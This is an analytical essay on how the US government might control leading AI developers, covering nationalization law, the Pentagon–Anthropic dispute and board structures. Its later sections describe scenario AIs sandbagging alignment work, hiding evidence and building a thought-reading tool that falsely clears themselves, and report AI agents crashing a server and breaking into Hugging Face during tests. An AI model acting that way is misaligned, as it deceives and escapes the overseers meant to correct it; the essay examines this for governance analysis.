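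Compensating the owners of a leading AI company would be very expensive. The leading labs belong to, or depend on, some of the most valuable companies in the world, and nobody knows how a court would price a firm that says it is a year away from superintelligence. Shareholders would ask for an enormous sum, and officials who had justified the takeover by calling the technology decisive would find it awkward to argue for a low valuation.

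### Why a company could not simply leave

Redwood Research argues that the President could fairly easily stop a company from moving abroad to avoid an expected takeover, without asking Congress. AI chips already fall under export controls, which apply even when a company ships its own chips out of the country. The President could also declare an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. Almost any move would involve some foreign bank, landlord or government. A company that tried to move despite these restrictions would be committing a crime.

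Courts have put some limits on IEEPA and recently ruled against President Trump's use of it for tariffs. Redwood Research thinks that ruling would be little help to a departing lab, because it dealt with tariffs, which are taxes, while a freeze is a restriction.

A leading developer couldn't move abroad in secret either. Smugglers move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, while the company would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. It could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would lose its data centres, its American investors and its access to any bank that wants to do business in the United States. What its researchers remembered probably wouldn't be enough to keep up with competitors still in the United States.

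These powers can stop a company from leaving without giving the government any say over what it trains. Outside armed conflict, IEEPA lets the President freeze property but not take ownership of it. Redwood Research expects him to block exits well before he nationalizes anything, if he ever does either. The power to block an exit still weakens a company's bargaining position, because the company can't get better terms by threatening to leave.

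### Control, one lever at a time

Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2024, Cheng and Katzke predicted soft nationalization without recommending it. They expected the government to use one policy measure after another as its national security worries grew, until it became hard to distinguish regulating a company from nationalizing it. They expected total nationalization only as a last resort.

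Skeptics of a takeover fear that it would make the country lose its lead, a concern that also holds the President back in *AI 2027*. They also point out that the largest developers are too valuable to buy, and that these companies' AI labs are too closely tied to the rest of the business to separate cleanly. An attempt would hurt shareholders across the technology industry and meet intense legal and political resistance. The skeptics' strongest argument is probably that the government has little to gain from a takeover if contracts, inspections and security rules can meet its needs.

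Cheng and Katzke list 13 sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. The table gives seven of them.

| Lever | Mild form | Severe form | A precedent they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on the lab's operations | Officials stationed permanently in the lab | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
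| Training of models | Reports on large training runs | A ban on some research | Pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous |
| Customers | A list of major customers | The government as sole distributor | Federal management of uranium |
| Computing power | Reports on who has how much | State ownership of major clusters | — |
| Staff | Security clearances | Researchers as government employees | Travel limits on Manhattan Project scientists |
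| Ownership | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company | Conrail, the railway company, 1976 |

Their examples show that they rarely expect the government to buy a company outright. In one, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers in 2027, and the government responds by restricting travel and placing officials inside the labs. In another, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones, and officials join the labs' boards. The government buys a company only in 2035, and that company is a biotech startup, which is much easier to buy than Google. The purchase comes after the startup's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses.

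The concept is rather loosely defined. The list includes ordinary government contracts, which a commenter pointed out are not nationalization of any kind, and the point was conceded in reply. If every form of regulation counts, the prediction is almost certain to come true. It is more informative if it means that officials will eventually choose executives or approve training runs while the company stays private.

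It also seems to assume that all of these means bring the company closer to the state, which is not what happened in the first serious conflict between the government and an AI company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose a target and fire by itself. These restrictions caused no trouble at first. According to the court record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic received a top-secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and reached an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

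In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that existing law wasn't written for what AI can do in surveillance, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include the "any lawful use" wording.

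Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. that Friday. If Anthropic didn't agree, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

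An expert said in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that both possible uses of the DPA, to change the contract or to change the model, would be "without precedent". Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against an American company would destroy the Act's bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

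Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the phase-out. He wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not an "out-of-control" AI company. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Several agencies blocked Claude within hours.

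By then the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare, so no court has had to decide whether the Act can force an AI company to hand over a model or change its terms.

Hegseth's formal designation, dated 3 March, excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. It rested on a four-page memo by his under secretary, Emil Michael, who called the company "hostile" and warned that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California under one law and in Washington, D.C. under the other.

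### Two courts, two answers

The first rulings were mixed. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government from enforcing its ban. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the other law. According to MeriTalk, this meant the company lost its Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

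According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit reached its decision by weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In most of the scenarios, the President acts in a crisis at least this serious, so a company that asked a court to stop him quickly might get a similar ruling.

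The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced its Mythos model and talked with senior White House officials about working together. In May government lawyers defended the designation in court while other officials were working out how to adopt Mythos (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence of such a risk. Once Claude is running on the military's systems, Anthropic can't see how the military uses it, change it or switch it off. She also found that the contractor ban went far beyond what the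 law allowed, but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost one claim, which was based on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. The company argued that the President had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin ruled that it hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. *Youngstown* is a good defence against a president who takes a company's property, though apparently a weaker one when he orders his own agencies not to buy its products.

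The Pentagon kept the designation under the second law. "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," Michael wrote a week later (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's comments had suggested otherwise, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. Most scenarios treat the government as a single actor, which makes a takeover look simpler than it would be.

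On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a system, and the majority decided that manipulation does not require bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that it had more than once refused tasks from government users. He also rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

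The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that a well-known refusal by Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention occurred while the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. She considered it a misunderstanding that Anthropic quickly helped to fix. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to the military's uncertainty about whether Claude would follow instructions.

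The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had been worried about deceptive saboteurs. She objected that the majority's reading makes a supplier a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint and warns that the law could become a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, but its worry is reasonable. An AI company that sells to the military now has to consider that it could lose more than the contract if it refuses the Pentagon's demands.

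On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, without a settlement. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

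Anthropic lost its place as a military supplier, and the Pentagon still didn't get Claude for the two uses that the company had refused. Anthropic still decides what to train and whom to sell to, but it told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

Unlike in *AI 2027*, the government could easily turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many others who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Anthropic had been as far ahead as OpenBrain, cutting it off would have meant giving up the best AI in the world, and the government would have found it harder to drop the DPA threat.

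The dispute also fits the idea of soft nationalization only partly. As Cheng and Katzke would have predicted, the government used a measure well short of ownership. But the measure distanced the company from the state, and officials who expel a supplier lose some influence over what it builds next.

### Shares and bills

The government could also acquire a stake in the company. In June 2026 President Trump discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies. His administration had already taken stakes in other industries, on very different terms. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board and with a promise to vote with the board on most matters. That year it also approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company in return for a "golden share", which gives the President a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

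The golden share cost the government almost nothing but gives officials much more say than the Intel stake, which is worth billions. For an AI company, a veto over training runs or over who gets the weights would matter far more than a tenth of the profits. A large stake without votes might even make the government less willing to restrain the company, since the Treasury would lose money whenever a model was not released.

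Congress could remove most of the legal doubts by passing a law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could demand a developer's code and model weights, much as in Veld's scenario. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive, the department would also have to draw up options for managing it, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not itself nationalize anything. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

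### What a takeover would not capture

Companies are easier to compel by law than their employees are. A DPA order binds the firm but can't make a researcher stay, and Cheng and Katzke note that forcing people to work for the state would amount to conscription. Staff at rival companies may also feel loyal to each other. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in the Washington case. If researchers at several companies objected to the same takeover, the government would have trouble finding replacements at other AI companies.

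Most AI developers also rent much of their computing power from a few cloud companies. A government that seized one of these developers would get its weights and contracts but not the data centres, and would need separate orders to keep the chips running. This dependence also makes developers easy to hurt. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military, so Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, read literally, would have stopped them from providing it with computing power. Until Lin struck the ban down, the government could have used it to cripple Anthropic without owning any of the company.

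Foreign investors also complicate a takeover. Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds have put money into Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest backers. Their governments would expect compensation, and the White House might need those governments' help with chips, energy or a treaty. But the foreign shareholdings also give the President an opening to use IEEPA, because they count as the foreign interest that the law requires.

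## Who sits in the deciding group on each branch?

A sovereign wealth fund can own part of Anthropic without having any say in what Claude learns, and most of the company's employees have little say either. Whether a company keeps control, shares it or loses it to the state, the deciding group would be small enough to fit around one large table. The branches differ in who belongs to that group and which of four powers each member holds: to train, use or stop the AI; to change its Spec; to see what it does; and to appoint or dismiss other members.

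### Inside the company

The notes to *AI 2027* list the OpenBrain staff who know in early 2027 what the company's best model can do: 10 executives, 140 researchers who make the AI more capable, 25 people in security and monitoring, 15 who deal with dangerous capabilities, and 10 who work on alignment.

The deciding group is even smaller. The chief executive decides whether to train and use a model, usually with a head of research who knows whether it is ready. A security chief strongly influences who sees the logs. The ten alignment researchers can advise by memo but don't take part in the decision.

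A company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive. OpenBrain's board hardly features in the story, but two of the real companies have given outsiders unusual powers over their boards.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. A nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a report by a coalition critical of the company's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. The committee can therefore overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a release.

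It is less clear how independent these people are. In September 2026, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman, who therefore helps to oversee himself. OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to name a second foundation-only director within a year, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so after ten months. The safety committee is made up of part-time board members and has no publicly known staff of its own.

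The committee's power may also not cover the decisions that matter most in the scenarios. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, the AI that its researchers come to suspect, so a power to block releases would not have applied to it. OpenAI's committee oversees development as well as release, but the company has not published what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Outsiders can't tell whether using a model internally or rewriting its Spec would count.

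At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing. The company's seven co-founders will jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9% and, in the filing's words, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares.

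*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes some odd rules for the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, who would then have some influence. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires.

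The trust can't order Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to switch off a model. It can replace directors, who can then replace him, but that could take longer than an intelligence explosion allows. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the trust also lacked a board majority in early October, because it had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is the company's president, and an investors' representative. Since the chief executive breaks ties, the trust's directors would have needed Daniela's or the investors' representative's support to outvote him. The trust could have changed this by filling the empty seat.

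Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who can overrule him on anything. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares with about half the votes. Hassabis is therefore probably the easiest of the three to overrule, but only other executives and owners of the same company can do it, and no separate body represents the public.

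Directors at the two companies also have different legal duties. On safety decisions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. On paper, a director who wanted to stop a profitable but suspicious model would have an easier argument at OpenAI.

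### The Oversight Committee

The joint committee in *AI 2027* starts in October 2027 with OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. The 6–4 vote on Agent-4 implies ten voting members, though the story doesn't specify how many come from the company and how many from the government.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee grows a month later, when OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals. It then has five to ten technology executives, some from the former rivals, and five to ten officials, including the President. Either side could therefore hold up to two thirds of the seats. Equal numbers would probably favour the President, who can dismiss most of the other officials. The executives were competitors a few weeks earlier and have less reason to vote together.

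The enlarged committee adopts four main rules:

- Every member must approve a change to the Spec.
- The AI puts the committee's formal orders above those of any single project leader, and a leader's orders above everyone else's.
- The AI should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, apart from those of ordinary consumers, who don't have the most powerful models.

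Without the third rule, a member could get around the first by leaving the Spec unchanged and having the AI train a successor to follow different rules.

Requiring unanimity gives each of 10 to 20 people a veto over the Spec. This prevents the others from writing a minority out of the chain of command, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the members later found a clause that favoured one of them, that person could block the correction. The veto doesn't cover how the committee uses the AI. In the story's one recorded vote, a majority is enough to keep a suspect AI running.

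During the 2028 election, the log rule prevents members from secretly asking the superintelligence for campaign advice. They can still plot against each other in private, but without its help.

Some members have fantasised about seizing power but hold back for several reasons, including the fear that their allies would betray them. The AI's readable reasoning would also make it hard to hide a loyalty to one faction. The committee's formal rules are therefore only part of what restrains its members, and they might work less well if nobody could read the AI's reasoning.

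### A government project

*The Project* in *Situational Awareness* does not list the members of the group that would run a state effort. Aschenbrenner illustrates the endgame with a photograph of General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led its main laboratory.

If the AGI project copied that arrangement, the President would have the final say. Defence and intelligence officials would advise him and control security. An appointed project head would decide on schedules and staff, and a scientific lead would run the research. The chief executives of the merged companies might become contractors, or one of them might become the scientific lead.

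Fewer people in this group than on the committee can say no. The President can dismiss the project head, who can dismiss the scientific lead, so the fourth power belongs mostly to the President. He could probably have the Spec changed without asking the chief executives. Officials would also control the logs and might classify them.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges the problem, writing that Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project. This slightly overstates the secrecy, since a few congressional leaders learned of it in 1944 and Henry Wallace, Vice President when it began, took part in early decisions. But Harry Truman, who succeeded Wallace, learned the details only after he became President. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

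Confirmation would let senators question a nominee for project head and reject one who seemed to be merely a loyalist, but it would give them no say in what that person did once confirmed. Congress would have more continuous influence through the project's budget. Aschenbrenner also hopes that democratic allies would act as a check, though he doesn't explain what they could veto.

### Who leaves and who gains a seat

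The table compares the same people's roles under all three arrangements. Its last column is partly inferred from the Manhattan Project because Aschenbrenner leaves so much unspecified.

| | Company keeps control | Joint committee | Government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's chief executive | Final say on training and use | One vote, later also a veto over the Spec | Contractor, or perhaps scientific lead |
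| Safety staff | Can warn executives | Can brief the committee | Can warn the scientific lead |
| Shareholders | Little say, unless they hold special shares | Almost none | Almost none |
| Rival companies' leaders | Run their own projects | Seats after the merger | Contractors, if they join |
| President | Can intervene from outside | Vote, veto over the Spec and general oversight | Final say |
| Defence and intelligence officials | Customers and security advisers | Some have seats | Run security and advise the President |
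| Congress | Can pass laws and hold hearings | Can issue subpoenas | Senate may confirm officials; Congress pays |
| Allied governments | Depend on what the company shows them | See obsolete models | A few may become partners |
| Foreign nationals on the staff | Mostly keep their jobs | Some lose them over security clearances | Many would probably need special permission |

Safety staff don't get a vote on any branch, though they are the most likely to notice a problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's ten alignment researchers have to persuade someone else to act, and their most effective move is a leak to a newspaper.

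The rival chief executives do best under the joint committee. They give up their own projects but gain a veto over the Spec of a much more powerful AI. Their shareholders get token payments for the computing power but no seat on the committee. If those shareholders had been able to vote on the deal, they might well have held out for more.

Congress may have a larger formal role in a government project than in either of the other arrangements. A public project on this scale needs appropriations and perhaps Senate-confirmed officials, while OpenBrain's committee comes from an amendment to an existing contract.

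### One decision, three groups

In *AI 2027*, the safety team at the leading AI company suspects that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, some copies get better at alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and somebody has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

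In a company, the safety team takes its concerns about the AI to the chief executive and perhaps a few colleagues. This group can stop the AI within minutes but can't do much about China, since a company has no authority to negotiate a treaty. To them, a pause mostly means giving up the lead. OpenBrain's leaders listen with interest but keep Agent-4 running.

Outsiders on a trust like Anthropic's or a committee like OpenAI's might disagree with the company's decision, but someone would have to tell them about it first. OpenAI had a smaller version of this problem in 2026. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and by 7 July OpenAI had patched it and resumed the tests. The agents later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing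 AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. Incident responders, whom nobody lists among the powerful, effectively decided not to pause in June. OpenAI did slow its training that August while it worked on new safeguards, after the break-in had become public and its next model had shown signs of critical hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

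A joint committee lets the safety team make its case to people who don't all work for the chief executive. The officials can also make a pause less damaging, because only they can offer to sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty. In the story, they apparently consider both options too extreme.

The committee then votes. The chief executive's compromise has an advantage because it sounds responsible and leaves the AI running. The leaders of the rival companies might have voted for a pause, but they join the committee only after that vote.

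After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies' contradictory answers convince the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The amount of evidence needed for a shutdown depends on who is judging, since *AI 2027* adds in a note that most people would have settled for far less.

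In a government project, the scientific lead would take the test results to the project head, who would take them to the President. In Aschenbrenner's example, news that China has stolen the weights arrives at the same time. The President doesn't need a majority to order a three-month delay that afternoon, call Beijing, or authorise sabotage. He also has more ways to make a pause feasible than either of the other groups.

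He also hears about the danger third-hand. An odd result from a noise experiment is harder to explain than "China has our weights," and a project head who has promised a date may not explain it well. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues on the Manhattan Project petitioned Truman over the use of the atomic bomb on Japan, but the petition went through official channels and Truman didn't see it before the bombing. An AI safety memo could get stuck the same way, and leaking it from a classified site would be a serious crime.

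Veld's scenario suggests this isn't inevitable. In it, the President orders Agent-4's shutdown on ambiguous evidence, but he can fall back on a rival company's AI. A President with a single national project would have no such fallback.

### When the seats mislead

All three versions of the decision assume that people can form their own view of the AI, but few members of these groups could. Anthropic's four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). They may be excellent at noticing when a manager is evasive, but none of them is known for research on AI alignment, and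 they would need somebody else to tell them what an ambiguous test result meant. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the trust looks suited to good governance in general and not to AI safety in particular.

Officials in *AI 2027* have the same difficulty. Of the 50 people who know about OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, only five come from the government's AI safety institute. When the companies merge later that year, the people who have thought least about superintelligence get titles and powers that will matter less within months and may give them no control by spring.

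Committee members who lack expertise would normally ask an adviser, but by then the best adviser is the AI. In the race ending, Agent-5 learns what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. It also builds a tool that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. The ten members still vote, but they have all relied on Agent-5, which is working toward a particular result.

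Members can't easily protect themselves by refusing the AI's advice. Some officials in the story refuse it, and rivals who use the AI outperform them. Over time, this would tend to fill the deciding group with people who trust the AI.

An aligned AI reduces the danger, but the group's members still don't judge independently. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions past Safer-3, and the President consults the same AI on foreign policy. Hundreds of thousands of copies prepare reports on questions their users are likely to ask. The company and the state are supposed to check each other, but they now get much of their advice from the same AI. By the time superintelligence arrives, AIs have also written most of the tests and arguments for its safety.

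The log rule has the same problem. No human could read the conversations of everyone in the project, so members need AI assistants to search them. If those assistants are untrustworthy, members can have access to every conversation and still miss the important ones. A hidden loyalty would have a similar effect, as in Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, where a committee votes on an AI that is secretly loyal to one of the committee's members.

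It would therefore help to know how many members have a source of judgement that doesn't depend on the leading AI, such as a rival's model, an older model they have good reason to trust, or a team of researchers who can still follow the work. A ten-person committee with one adviser could have fewer independent sources of judgement than three executives who each listen to different people.

If the AI does obey the committee, disagreements among its members can let outsiders regain influence. In an appendix about who ends up ruling, *AI 2027* describes Congress as nearly helpless against a united committee that commands all the AIs in government, industry and the military. If the committee is split, no faction can use the AIs against Congress, and members who favour democracy can go to legislators or the press. Some of the other members might then give up part of their power rather than defend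 it in public.

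## Is power safer with executives, with officials, or spread more widely?

People who disagree about who should control the leading AI often fear different things. Aschenbrenner mostly fears China and unaccountable chief executives. Free-market writers fear the government, while *AI 2040* warns about control by any small group, as well as about the AI itself. An arrangement that reduces one of these dangers can make another worse. For instance, a government project might keep the model's weights away from spies but give a president who wants to stay in office for life the means to do so.

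### Aschenbrenner's chain of command

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence needs a "sane chain of command" and that only the government has one. He compares it to nuclear weapons, noting that hardly anyone would let Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal, or let a nonprofit's board decide to seize it. If superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon of all, he thinks the radical proposal is to leave it with private chief executives and hope they turn out to be benevolent dictators.

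He calls his next argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions over newly designed ones. The US military could already seize power or kill most of the country's civilians. Courts, laws, elections and military norms, such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, have long prevented this. The special governance structures of AI labs, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

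Aschenbrenner doesn't think competition between companies would solve the problem either. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, noting that Americans don't keep the government's arsenal in check by giving many companies their own.

The OpenAI example is a good reason to doubt that a board can control a chief executive, but it is only one case. Altman won largely because most of the staff threatened to leave with him, and that threat would matter less once AI did most of the work.

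A bigger problem is that the government's institutions passed their tests under conditions that superintelligence would remove. Generals' good habits won't protect anyone if obedient AI systems have replaced the people who could refuse a president's orders. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher warns that if the country automates its military and executive branch without also improving its checks and balances, "we may never be free again". Fisher wants institutions that would survive even the election of a would-be tyrant, a much harder test than the one Aschenbrenner says they have passed.

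The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics. A president could hardly threaten to bomb the cities that vote against him. Superintelligence would be good at nearly everything, including winning political struggles. That no president has used the nuclear arsenal to become a dictator is therefore weak evidence about what a president might do with superintelligence.

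Part of the argument still holds, because somebody accountable to voters should be able to overrule a chief executive who commands something like an army. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* reaches a similar conclusion from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, arguing that a nation-state must keep its monopoly on the use of force. But governments keep that monopoly without making every explosive or aircraft themselves. The argument supports strong regulation and a power to intervene. Aschenbrenner's case for The Project also depends on his claims about spies and how fast the government would have to act.

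### Taking the companies for the public

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over for nearly the opposite political reasons. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Ackerman notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and finds it nihilistic that people with such beliefs keep building it. Many people suspect that these warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the product is before the companies sell shares to the public. Ackerman argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and that neither possibility is a reason to leave the owners alone.

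Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because such a law needs a threshold, and California's AI safety law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. But it is still reasonable to worry when a company drafts the rules for when the government may overrule it.

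Ackerman wrote a second piece, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), because so many readers had mistaken his column for a bailout proposal. One reader had told him about the huge sums France paid owners when it nationalized industries in the 1980s, but Ackerman wants the owners of AI companies to get nothing. He calls this a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and he proposes the Defense Production Act as the means.

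The Act no longer allows seizures, though, and the owners would have a constitutional right to compensation. A government could perhaps ruin a company and then buy what was left at a low price, but it would still need to persuade a court that it hadn't taken the owners' property.

It is also unclear how the public would control the companies once they were seized. Ackerman complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State, but a president who took the companies under a defence law would probably hand them to that state's agencies. The proposal requires a public owner that the President does not control, which would be difficult to design quickly.

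The economic part of the case doesn't require officials to run anything. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, which would let the public share in the profits even if the companies' managers stayed. Giving the shares to households would do the same without giving the Treasury a reason to protect the industry. This might satisfy people who mainly fear losing their jobs to AI, but unless the shares came with votes, it would do nothing for people who fear that a chief executive will abuse his power.

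### What officials could do with a monopoly

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, rejects both the security argument and the left's argument for state control. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that state ownership, or even a large government stake, would slow innovation, encourage cronyism, weaken the country against its rivals and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

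The points about innovation and foreign rivals will persuade only readers who want AI to move quickly. Thierer notes that some of today's leading firms were unknown a few years ago, and he is probably right to doubt that officials would have picked them. But someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast to control might prefer a slow state monopoly.

Thierer's discussion of cronyism draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the existing firms' interests with the public's. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the airlines' influence over the board was so entrenched that the best remedy was to abolish the board, and he helped Congress do so. A government that relied on one AI developer for its defence would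 be in a worse position than the board was, because it couldn't let the developer fail. Something like this happens in *AI 2027* when the President shields OpenBrain from regulation.

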